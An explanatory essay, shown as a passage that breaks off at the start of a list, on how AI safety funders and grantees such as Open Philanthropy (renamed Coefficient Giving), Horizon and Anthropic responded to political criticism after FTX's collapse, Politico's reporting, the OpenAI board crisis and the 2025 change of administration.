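# How AI safety funders and their grantees responded to political backlash after 2023

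## Who funded AI safety advocacy, and what turned politics against it

AI safety advocacy tries to persuade governments to guard against severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or systems that escape human control. In the United States, philanthropy funded its growth, with much of the money coming from a handful of people who had made fortunes in technology. For years, few politicians paid attention to who these donors were. More began to do so between November 2022 and January 2025, because of a cryptocurrency fraud, a series of newspaper investigations, a fight on the board of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) and a change of president.

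Many of the donors had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how money and time can do the most good. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, dates it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. The early work was mostly comparing charities by how much good they did per dollar. A later strand, longtermism, gives great weight to people who do not exist yet, so that even a small cut in the risk of human extinction can outweigh helping many people today. That reasoning led some adherents to turn from malaria to engineered pandemics and AI. However, global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI, according to Zachary Robinson,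 head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it, in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). EA has no leader and no agreed test of membership, so "EA-linked" can describe someone who sits on the board of an EA charity or someone whose employer once took a grant.

### The funders and their grantees

The largest of the funders was Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, an arm of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's staff find and recommend grants, and Good Ventures or a similar vehicle pays for them. The group left GiveWell in 2017, partly because it did "significantly more debatable work" and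 its founders did not want that work to damage GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness and lack of controversy (Karnofsky, 2017, *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*). The worry that a grant could harm the reputation of an associated organisation therefore predates the political attacks on these funders.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which takes applications and asks several outside evaluators how to divide money from him and a few other donors. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. The institute both makes grants and campaigns. In March 2023 it published the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its biggest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency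 network Ethereum, so it never depended on Moskovitz the way many other groups did. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give and manages funds for them.

Among their grantees, think tanks received the most money. Many of the figures here come from Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million from Open Philanthropy ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, which made up almost all of its funding. The RAND Corporation, a much older and larger research institute, received $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million the next month for biosecurity. Fellowships received far less. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first class of fellows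 at what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical knowledge and places them in government offices and think tanks. The Center for AI Safety, which does research and advocacy, received $5.2 million late in 2022. It went on to organise the May 2023 statement in which leading researchers and executives warned of a "risk of extinction from AI". Open Philanthropy had also given $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit laboratory.

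US tax law limits how such money can be used. A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts. It may lobby only within limits and may not take part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organisation, may lobby freely and may do some campaigning as long as that is not its main activity. Its donors get no deduction, and it usually need not name them publicly. Open Philanthropy became a limited liability company instead. Karnofsky wrote that it did so because a private foundation would have had less freedom to spend staff time on opportunities outside the 501(c)(3) world. He allowed that these might one day include political contributions. The company gave up the tax deduction on its own running costs and stopped filing the forms that nonprofits file, though the foundations that paid the grants continued to file theirs. Karnofsky still expected the vast majority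 of its recommendations to go to charities.

### FTX and disgrace by association

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then the most famous donor in effective altruism, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. He told journalists that he had gone into finance only because of "earning to give", the effective altruist idea of doing good by taking a lucrative job and donating the proceeds. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with plans to give away at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, including $15 million for Longview and $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism (Kahn, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*). FTX's foundation and related nonprofits together claimed $190 million in donations (Gamboa, 2022).

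Many recipients had already spent money in the expectation of grants that had not been fully paid. ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, had received the first part of a $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family foundation and learned that the rest was on hold. On 10 November the Future Fund's team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned and told grantees in a statement that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. One organiser estimated in The Christian Science Monitor's *Wider fallout from a crypto collapse* that the movement had lost about a third of its funding. That is one person's guess, but the scale of the Future Fund's plans makes it believable.

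Grantees that had already received their money then had to consider giving it back. US bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company reclaim some gifts it made before failing, in order to repay creditors, and FTX's new managers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations. Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay the estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A court-appointed examiner reported in 2024 that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them. BERI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, returned all its FTX funds. The Center for AI Safety resisted for a time, rejecting a request for information about money it had received between May and September 2022. FTX's new management went to court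 for that information in October 2023, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

Other funders now had to answer for more than an unlucky association with Bankman-Fried. Critics argued that EA's focus on consequences had excused the fraud, since a person who expects to do enormous good with money may feel entitled to take it. Moskovitz himself gave this some support, tweeting that EA had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or supplied a convenient rationalisation, and adding, "Either is bad." MacAskill, who had advised the Future Fund, denied it. He said that fraud abandoned the movement's principles, and cited passages in which he and Ord had warned against causing harm now for the sake of later good. Kahn notes that the passages weaken this defence by relying partly on a utilitarian argument, that harm is a mistake because the bad publicity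 would hurt the cause. Others criticised the movement's judgement rather than its philosophy, saying it should have avoided donors whose wealth came from cryptocurrency. An investigation that Effective Ventures commissioned from the law firm Mintz found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud, but this did not address the complaint about judgement.

### Politico and the charge of hidden influence

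For the first eleven months the damage was mostly reputational, among donors, journalists and philosophers. It reached Congress on 13 October 2023, when Politico published an investigation by Brendan Bordelon. He reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had chosen Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation, and each of the three senators had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing companies that work on advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

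Bordelon's sources complained about concealment and about the funders' interests in the AI industry. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the fellows came from. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a supposedly separate foundation. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI; Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, sat on Anthropic's board; and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so rules drafted with the fellows' help might entrench them. She and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an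 AI Bill of Rights, also feared that talk of extinction would crowd out bias, misinformation and other present harms.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said in the article that the funder "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", even while Horizon's founders were still its consultants. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said that the programme pursued no particular policy, did not select for belief in long-term AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Both men pointed to older fellowships on the same model, such as TechCongress. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial stake in Anthropic, and Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from his investment back into philanthropy. Levine also disputed Raji's argument, saying that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden rich laboratories and leave start-ups alone. Which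 of them was right depends on which models a law covers, and in October 2023 Congress had not decided that. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners", which does not fit well with the theory that Anthropic's friends were writing rules for its benefit.

Disclosure of Open Philanthropy's influence was patchy, but this fell well short of a secret operation. Much of the evidence came from pages that Horizon and Open Philanthropy had themselves put online, including the fellows' names, biographies and placements. But Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's budget it still supplied. A document from August 2022 had invited candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks,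 though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. That wording had since disappeared from Horizon's description of the programme. A RAND researcher had sent a licensing plan to about 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet because, RAND said, it was not final. Even so, Fortune (2023) told its newsletter readers within days that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

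The first to object to this money were mostly academics and ethics specialists who wanted more AI regulation or a different kind. Conservatives raised objections too. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes "a small army of fellows" whose work sometimes touched on EA goals, including export controls on advanced chips. In Politico's follow-up, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, critics extended their complaint from Horizon to the balance of the whole debate, and one called funding for AI policy staff "overwhelmingly lopsided".

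### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023, five weeks after the first Politico story, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted, and he was back within five days. The nonprofit board that controlled the company had six members when it dismissed him: Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

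Semafor made the accusation that stuck, that effective altruism had already produced Bankman-Fried and had now helped bring a leading technology company close to ruin. Fortune (2023) made the same connection between Sam Bankman-Fried and Sam Altman, but more cautiously. The outlets disagreed on how many of the directors were effective altruists. An OpenAI spokesman had said shortly before that none of them was. The Daily Beast called that false, pointing out that McCauley sat on the UK board of the Centre for Effective Altruism and that she and Toner were both on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research body with roots in the same Oxford circle. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* also counts those two. Semafor counted three by adding D'Angelo, but two is the safer count because his better documented connection was commercial, through his seat on the board of Asana,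 Moskovitz's software company. Funders had another reason to be uncomfortable, since Toner worked at CSET and McCauley at RAND, and Open Philanthropy supported both organizations.

The presence of EA directors on OpenAI's board does not show that EA was the reason it fired Altman. Better evidence came in 2026, when the former directors testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Toner said that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns, and she described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than a single act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Sutskever had been considering his own doubts for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the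 truth. McCauley spoke of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman denied the accusations, saying "I was not trying to deceive the board," and attributed part of the trouble to misunderstandings (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The court dismissed Musk's claims, but those concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict does not settle who was right about the firing.

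The directors had every motive to present their decision as one about honesty, but Sutskever and Murati made matching complaints, and neither is reported to have belonged to an EA organisation. Safety was also a concern. McCauley said that she worried about the board's oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. The fairest reading is that the directors lost confidence in an executive they were supposed to supervise, and that the company's work on AI made this seem more urgent to them. Their reasons hardly mattered politically, because critics could now say, without having to study grant records, that people from the funders' world had been given real power over a business and had nearly destroyed it in a weekend.

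### January 2025

By 2024 the funders also faced organised opposition with its own money. IBM and Meta led a loose lobbying campaign against strict rules for advanced models, alongside the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, had called himself "freaked out" by such models the year before, but he now wanted to know exactly what the threat was before legislating.

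In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs to the government and share their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own order, which treated Biden's AI policies as barriers to American innovation and called for AI systems free of ideological bias. That February, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future.

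None of this was aimed at Open Philanthropy or effective altruism by name, and new presidents often revoke their predecessors' orders. But the access that funders had paid for lost value, because a think tank with good access to the Biden White House had to start again with officials who saw safety regulation as the problem. The Trump administration later sought limits on state AI laws, through a moratorium that the Senate voted down in July 2025 and an executive order that December, and in 2026 it attacked effective altruism directly. Until then, hostility to the policy was mostly separate from hostility to the donors. "Backlash" here means political criticism that faults the source of the money as well as the proposed policy.

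### Telling an adaptation from an ordinary change

After 2023, funders and grantees changed their names, donors, allies and places of work. Some of these changes would have happened without the backlash. Organisations also rebrand when they outgrow a name, and they look for new donors because depending on one is always risky. A change counts as an adaptation to the backlash if it came after the criticism, the people responsible gave the criticism as a reason, and no other cause explains it just as well.

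Timing alone proves little, because nearly everything in this field happened after some criticism. It is most useful for ruling out the backlash as a cause. Stated reasons are better evidence, but they can mislead in both directions. Admitting to bending under pressure invites more of it, so a funder's silence does not show that pressure played no part. A funder may also blame politics to avoid telling a grantee that its work was disappointing. The most important question is whether the organisation would have done the same thing if nobody had attacked its donors. A change can count as an adaptation even if the backlash was only part of the reason for it. But if another motive would have been enough by itself, the change counts only if there is direct evidence that the criticism also played a part.

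The loss of FTX's money reshaped the field in ways that could be mistaken for an early response to political backlash. Within days of the collapse, Open Philanthropy suspended most new commitments in its longtermist programmes, which covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the EA community. It also invited applications from grantees who had lost Future Fund support, to be judged by the same standard as other applications. Over the winter, its staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and set a new bar based on how far down the list the available money would reach. By dollar value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own grants would clearly have passed the new bar, and about 70% would have passed under certain conditions. Its central estimate was 55%.

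Politico's charges cannot have been the cause, because its first article was still most of a year away. The disgrace of FTX came early enough to have played a part, but the reasons Open Philanthropy gave were all about supply and demand: more good projects were now asking one funder for money, the field had been growing, and a fall in the share price of Facebook's parent company, Meta, had reduced what Moskovitz and Tuna could give. Those reasons are enough to explain the decision. Even if FTX had failed through honest mismanagement, without criminal charges or embarrassment, the Future Fund's grantees would still have needed rescue and Open Philanthropy would have had to choose among them. Bankruptcy law explains the repayments to the estate just as plainly.

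Inside Philanthropy's *The Philanthropic Fallout from the Collapse of FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022) argued that the greater harm was "to reputations, not balance sheets". It was assessing philanthropy as a whole, including investors whose FTX stakes were a small part of their wealth. Its conclusion doesn't explain that winter's grant decisions, though it may well be right over the long run, even for AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism had listed the loss of major donors and a major loss of reputation as separate risks in its filings with the British charity regulator. FTX's collapse caused both at once, and they called for different remedies.

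When Effective Ventures settled with the FTX estate, it also announced that it would break up and make the Centre for Effective Altruism and its other projects independent. Its leaders said that the events of the past year had shown the drawbacks of centralisation. The most likely motive is that a legal claim against one charity had endangered every project it housed; neither a shortage of money nor pressure from politicians explains the decision. In the first days after FTX collapsed, Devex reported that some organisations that had taken money tied to Bankman-Fried were beginning to distance themselves from him. That looks more like a response to disgrace than to lost income, because their grants were in doubt whatever they said about him.

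## Distancing from the effective altruism name

Distancing means publicly dropping or denying a link with effective altruism. Dropping the name is easier than giving up a grant, a donor or an ally. An organisation can do it without changing its beliefs, its grants or anything else, so outsiders have trouble telling what other change, if any, the distancing reflects.

### What a denial can mean

Someone who says "we are not effective altruists" may never have held the movement's views, or may have held them once and given them up. They may still hold them but refuse the label because it is unpopular or suggests other views that they reject. Or they may want to hide the fact that effective altruists fund their work. They could also hide this without denying anything, by leaving the donor off a web page.

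The OpenAI spokesman's claim that none of the company's directors was an effective altruist was plausible for Adam D'Angelo, whose business connection to Moskovitz is poor evidence of his moral philosophy. It was less plausible for Tasha McCauley, given her position as a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism. She may have disliked the label, or thought that a trustee need not share the movement's outlook, but anyone who relied on the spokesman's claim would have wanted to know about that position.

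Of the grantees, Horizon came closest to having a hidden funding link. Some time after August 2022, it dropped its invitation to candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks. This made the funder's purpose harder to see, but its identity remained public because Open Philanthropy's website still showed the grant. Horizon's director also did not say how much of the budget came from Open Philanthropy.

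The edit came before Politico's article, so the article cannot have prompted it. FTX's collapse, which fell between the two versions, might have, but Horizon might also have changed the wording because it had grown and wanted a wider range of applicants. Without a stated reason, the change of wording does not count as an adaptation to the backlash.

Open Philanthropy also renamed the work that it had called "longtermist" when FTX failed. By November 2025, it used the heading "global catastrophic risks." The newer term is easier to defend in Washington because longtermism is a contested philosophical doctrine, and many people who have never heard of it would like to prevent a catastrophe. The term may also be more accurate, since a grantmaker who expects dangerous AI within a decade can justify a grant without a theory about people living thousands of years from now.

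### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

The largest funder's name change is much harder to classify. The old name did not refer to effective altruism, so dropping it did not remove an EA label. But that name had appeared in extensive press coverage over the years, including Politico's investigation.

*The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) is an account by Coefficient Giving's first director of communications, who joined in the summer of 2024 and made it a priority to reconsider how the organisation presented itself. In February 2025 the leadership team debated whether to keep the name and refresh the website or to rebrand completely. They decided to pursue both options and change the name only if they found one they loved. A naming agency proposed "Coefficient Giving", which the organisation unveiled to staff at a retreat in October and launched publicly on 18 November.

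The organisation's main stated reason for the change was that it now worked with many donors. For most of its history its staff had in effect been the outsourced staff of Good Ventures, and many outsiders still thought the two were the same, though this had become less true. In his launch essay (Coefficient Giving, 2025), chief executive Alexander Berger wrote that the organisation had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than double that so far in 2025. He called the expansion of this work "a key reason" for the change. The old programmes became funds that other donors could join.

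Open Philanthropy also changed its name because people confused it with better-known organisations. *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, its announcement on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion board, describes journalists who thought it was part of OpenAI and potential grantees who thought they were meeting the Open Society Foundations. The Open Society Foundations are the philanthropy of George Soros, whom American conservatives have attacked for years, so a funder trying to talk to Republicans had good reason to avoid being mistaken for them. This confusion was unrelated to effective altruism, so wanting to avoid it does not show that the funder was distancing itself from the movement.

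When the founders chose the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, "open" referred partly to their openness to many causes and partly to their unusual transparency. Staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and even wrote publicly about the possible drawbacks of new hires. Coefficient Giving said that this "didn't scale well" as the organisation grew, and that openness was now one value among several. That is believable for an organisation giving away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But the old name had also become awkward to defend. When its spokesman refused to tell Politico what it had spent on the Horizon fellows, the refusal looked worse because the organisation had "Open" in its name.

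The published reasons for the name change do not include criticism of effective altruism. *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), Vox's interview with Berger, introduced the organisation as "inescapably associated with" the movement. When the interviewer asked what problem the old arrangement had failed to solve, Berger replied, "There's not a problem that it's trying to solve". He said the aim was to fulfil the founders' original ambition of helping other people in Moskovitz and Tuna's position. This fits the main published reason, though his colleagues had just described several problems with the old name.

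The organisation's public statements differed by audience. The phrase "effective altruism" does not appear in Berger's essay, the account of the new name or the press release. On the EA Forum, where readers would worry about the subject, the organisation raised it in its own list of questions. It answered "Nope" to whether its relationship with EA had changed, and said it would keep funding groups such as the Centre for Effective Altruism. The team that had supported the EA community kept the same members and work, but its budget now came from two funds instead of one programme.

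The press release from Coefficient Giving (2025) also omits AI safety, although Berger's essay lists early support for the field among the organisation's main achievements. The press release instead highlights work on global health, housing and farm animals, along with Nobel Prize-winning research that used AI to design proteins, and quotes Bill Gates praising the funder. A press release has to leave things out, and AI was only one of more than a dozen causes, but it was also the cause that had brought the organisation most of its political trouble.

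An outsider could reasonably conclude that the organisation was distancing itself, even if it had other aims too. The timing is consistent with this, as the leadership met more than two years after FTX's collapse, 16 months after Politico's first story and within weeks of Trump's return to office. The wish to recruit new donors also provides a motive, since a billionaire who wants to fund malaria nets may not want to be associated with a controversy about AI. On this view, the published reason and the unspoken one are compatible, because the organisation wanted more donors and some would be easier to recruit under a name with less history.

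The people responsible for the new name did not cite criticism of EA as a reason, though, and the organisation's work with other donors explains the change at least as well. It had pooled funds and outside money, so it could no longer be accurately described as a single couple's foundation. Even if nobody had attacked Moskovitz's giving, it would still have needed to tell other donors that it could take their money. There is therefore a strong case that it would have renamed itself anyway. Direct evidence that the backlash also played a part, such as minutes of the February meeting or instructions to the naming agency, could change that conclusion, but the launch documents contain none.

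Even if the renaming had been meant to distance the organisation from effective altruism (EA), it would have been a half-hearted attempt. Berger told Vox that the "efficient" in "Coefficient" was a nod to cost-effectiveness, the idea most closely tied to EA. The organisation still chose causes that are important, neglected and tractable, and it restated its belief that animal suffering matters morally. It also told the movement's members in writing that its relationship with them had not changed. The omissions from the press release show, at most, that it preferred not to bring up EA with people who had not asked.

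Name changes are in any case common among effective altruism organizations. One reader of the Forum announcement complained that there were far too many, and that each one cost money and made the organization less recognizable. Another defended Ambitious Impact's change, saying that it had started by incubating new charities and needed a broader name once it moved into other work. Most of the other comments were about whether "Coefficient Giving" was too nerdy and how to shorten it.

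The launch also changed how the funder discloses its grants and donors. This drew less notice than the choice of name but may matter more to critics, because it bears more directly on hidden funding. Each fund now has its own page with featured grants, in place of one central database, and lists the contributing donors who agree to be named. If researchers can no longer search all the grants in one place, or if a large donor to the AI fund chooses anonymity, the next investigation like Politico's will be harder to carry out. The organisation presented the change as part of turning programmes into funds and did not connect it with scrutiny.

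### Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is not a grantee, but critics treat it and the safety-aligned funders as a single network. Its early investors included Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. Anthropic's leaders, unlike Coefficient Giving's, have explicitly denied the connection.

In 2025 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired that she was not an expert on effective altruism, thought the term a bit outdated, and did not "identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the constitution setting out how Claude should behave, told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, cite these remarks as part of an effort by Anthropic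 to distance itself from the movement, and add that Dario Amodei, the chief executive and Daniela's brother, has insisted in interviews that he is not a member.

The documented ties are close:

- Daniela Amodei's husband is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and built what became Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei once shared a home with him, as AFP reported in The Standard's *Effective Altruism*.
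- Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 to work on safety. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had not announced the hire, although he had put it on his LinkedIn page and a spokesperson confirmed it.
- Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell the 67th. Askell was formerly married to William MacAskill.
- When Wired published its article, Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to exercise significant control over the company.

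Daniela Amodei said that she does not identify with the term "effective altruism", that it is outdated, and that she is no expert on the subject. Nobody else can refute the first claim, because it is about herself. The second is harder to accept, since the movement still runs conferences and its central charity had a seat among her company's trustees. The third claim is the weakest because, although it may be true by academic standards, she is married to Karnofsky and likely knows more than it suggests.

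She gave a better answer in a later interview, saying that some people overlap with a political ideology in some ways without having a political affiliation, and that this was more how she thought about effective altruism. She acknowledged common ground and rejected only the label. Some effective altruists who had mocked her remarks in Wired thought the new answer was more accurate, though they suspected that the mockery had helped produce it.

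The founders' philanthropy supports her comparison. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that employees had separately pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company was matching. According to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*, he also criticised wealthy people in technology for dismissing philanthropy as fraudulent or useless. Effective altruists hope the rich will make pledges this large, but the pledges don't prove allegiance, since other billionaires have promised to give away most of their money, and Amodei's examples of good philanthropy were the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV.

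It is unclear whether Dario Amodei left the effective altruism (EA) movement or was never part of it. AFP's report in Khaleej Times describes him as a key figure in EA's early days who "now distances himself", which suggests that he left. His reported denials are in the present tense and fit either account. Saying he is "not a member" settles little, because the movement has no formal membership. To show that he had left, he would need to say what he once believed and what changed his mind. The early pledge makes it hard to argue that he was never close to EA, but signing it did not commit him to longtermism or to a particular policy on AI.

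It is also unclear whether Anthropic's denials were a response to the backlash. They came after the collapse of FTX and the OpenAI crisis, and Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to avoid a disgraced label, since it sells to businesses and governments and by 2026 was preparing to go public. But the Amodeis had not publicly embraced the label before FTX collapsed either. If anything changed, it was probably that journalists began asking the founders about the label, which they had not needed to address before. Despite the denials, the memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 named Dario Amodei.

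Some critics go further and allege concealment. *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (Orlowski, 2026), a hostile opinion piece in the online magazine Spiked, claims that a Wall Street Journal profile of Askell exposed an influence "previously kept well hidden". But Politico had reported Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic and Karnofsky's marriage in October 2023, more than two years earlier. Anthropic's leaders can fairly be criticized for playing down these ties, but that is a less serious complaint than Orlowski's because anyone could look them up.

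### The Centre for Effective Altruism keeps the name

The Centre for Effective Altruism took the opposite course. In the autumn of 2026, the New York Post was calling the movement a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller, a conservative website, had called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". Robinson told AFP, in the report Khaleej Times carried, that he saw the scrutiny as an opportunity to open up, because "people are curious to learn about us now." He thought some of the movement's ideas were strange enough for people to misunderstand them in good faith, and that its members could do more to explain how they approach hard questions and trade-offs.

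Robinson gave the criticism as a reason for explaining more, so his openness is better documented as a response to the backlash than Coefficient Giving's new name is. His openness was not wholly new, as the Centre had already written about building effective altruism's brand. He also said the movement was "on an up right now" after several difficult years, and pointed to attendance at its New York conference in mid-October. Conference attendance reflects enthusiasm among people who are already interested, so it does not show that he had persuaded any of the movement's opponents.

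The Centre for Effective Altruism had less choice than other organisations about whether to distance itself from the name. It exists to support the movement, and it could hardly raise money for effective altruism while declining to discuss it. Staff at a think tank working on export controls, by contrast, need a hearing from people who may dislike the movement, and explaining shrimp welfare takes time away from discussing chips. The Centre's approach may therefore be a poor one for its allies.

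Openness is also difficult in practice because nobody can speak for effective altruism as a whole. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit and attended the conference, called EA "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". By that description, a person could share all of EA's values and see no reason to call themselves an effective altruist, which is close to what Daniela Amodei said in her later interview.

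### Is distancing dishonest?

Many of the sharpest complaints about distancing come from effective altruists themselves. Wired's article set off a long argument among them, including Anthropic employees, about whether the company's leaders had been candid. The case against distancing runs roughly as follows:

1. The speaker has substantial ties to effective altruism, through money, staff or ideas.
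2. The audience would want to know about those ties when judging what the speaker says.
3. The speaker's words or silence leave the audience believing that the ties are weaker than they are.
4. The speaker knows this and could easily correct it.
5. Knowingly leaving people with a false belief about something that matters to them is dishonest, even if every word spoken was true.

Substantial ties are easy to show for Coefficient Giving and Anthropic. They are much less clear for a think tank that took one grant among dozens, and careless critics most often make mistakes in such cases. Whether the audience would want to know about a tie depends on what kind it is. A senator weighing advice on AI licensing has good reason to ask whether the adviser's funder holds shares in an AI company. The adviser's views on animal welfare are irrelevant, and a journalist who demands them may only be looking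 for something embarrassing.

Defenders of distancing argue mainly that the label itself can mislead. Anthropic employs both committed effective altruists and people with no interest in the movement, and some of its fiercest opponents are effective altruists who think it should not be building such powerful systems. Calling Anthropic "an EA company" would suggest an agreement that does not exist. The same applies to a grantee whose staff and donors disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, or about what to do for people who are not yet born. Once opponents have associated the name with shrimp welfare, digital minds and Sam Bankman-Fried, a person who accepts it may give a less accurate impression of herself than one who refuses it.

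This is a good defence of refusing the label, but it does not excuse vagueness about the underlying facts. An organisation can say that it does not consider itself part of effective altruism and, in the same answer, say who funds it, which of its directors hold posts in the movement and where its leaders agree with it. That answer would deceive nobody, whatever they thought of the label. Daniela Amodei's answer to Wired falls short of this standard, and her later one comes much closer. Coefficient Giving gave a full account on the EA Forum and a partial one in its press release, although the release named Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna. Horizon acknowledged its funder but did not say what share of its budget the funder provided.

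It is harder to judge what the speakers knew and intended. An interview is a bad place to give a nuanced account of one's moral history, particularly when the interviewer may print only the most damaging line. One Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist thought the Wired quotations gave a misleading picture of the company, but sympathised with people when journalists confront them with old statements taken out of context. These pressures reasonably excuse a clumsy answer, but they would not excuse a prepared statement or the same clumsy answer repeated over several years.

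Few people dispute that true statements can deceive, but that does not oblige anyone to disclose everything. Most people think the duty to disclose grows with a speaker's power and with how much others rely on their advice. On that view, a junior researcher may keep quiet about which conferences she attends, but the president of a leading AI company or a funder paying for congressional staff owes the public much more disclosure.

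Effective altruists also object, more on grounds of fairness than honesty, that people who took jobs, money or ideas from the movement and then disowned it have left others to deal with its bad reputation. Each person's decision to leave is sensible, but together the departures mean that the movement is no longer associated with people whose conduct might have improved its reputation, and that Bankman-Fried is still the effective altruist most of the public can name.

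## Withdrawing from grants that put a funder's reputation at risk

Unlike distancing, withdrawal changes what a funder pays for, and the funder may say little about it. A funder can do either without the other. When Coefficient Giving took its new name, it told effective altruists that it would keep supporting them, but its largest partner had already stopped paying for several kinds of work that many of them valued. Withdrawal is usually worse for grantees because losing half their budget may force them to close, while they can keep working if a funder only avoids mentioning them.

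In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It would not close any whole programme and expected its total giving to keep rising, but by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the decision, estimates that Good Ventures grants about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. By that estimate, the cuts came to less than $30 million a year, which is small for Good Ventures but could be most of the money in a field with few other donors.

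### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Good Ventures did not name the areas. Berger (2024), in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, brought the news to the EA Forum on 14 June and gave one example. Readers and grantees supplied others, and Berger mentioned a few more when he announced a partial reversal in October 2025. Put together, their accounts give this list:

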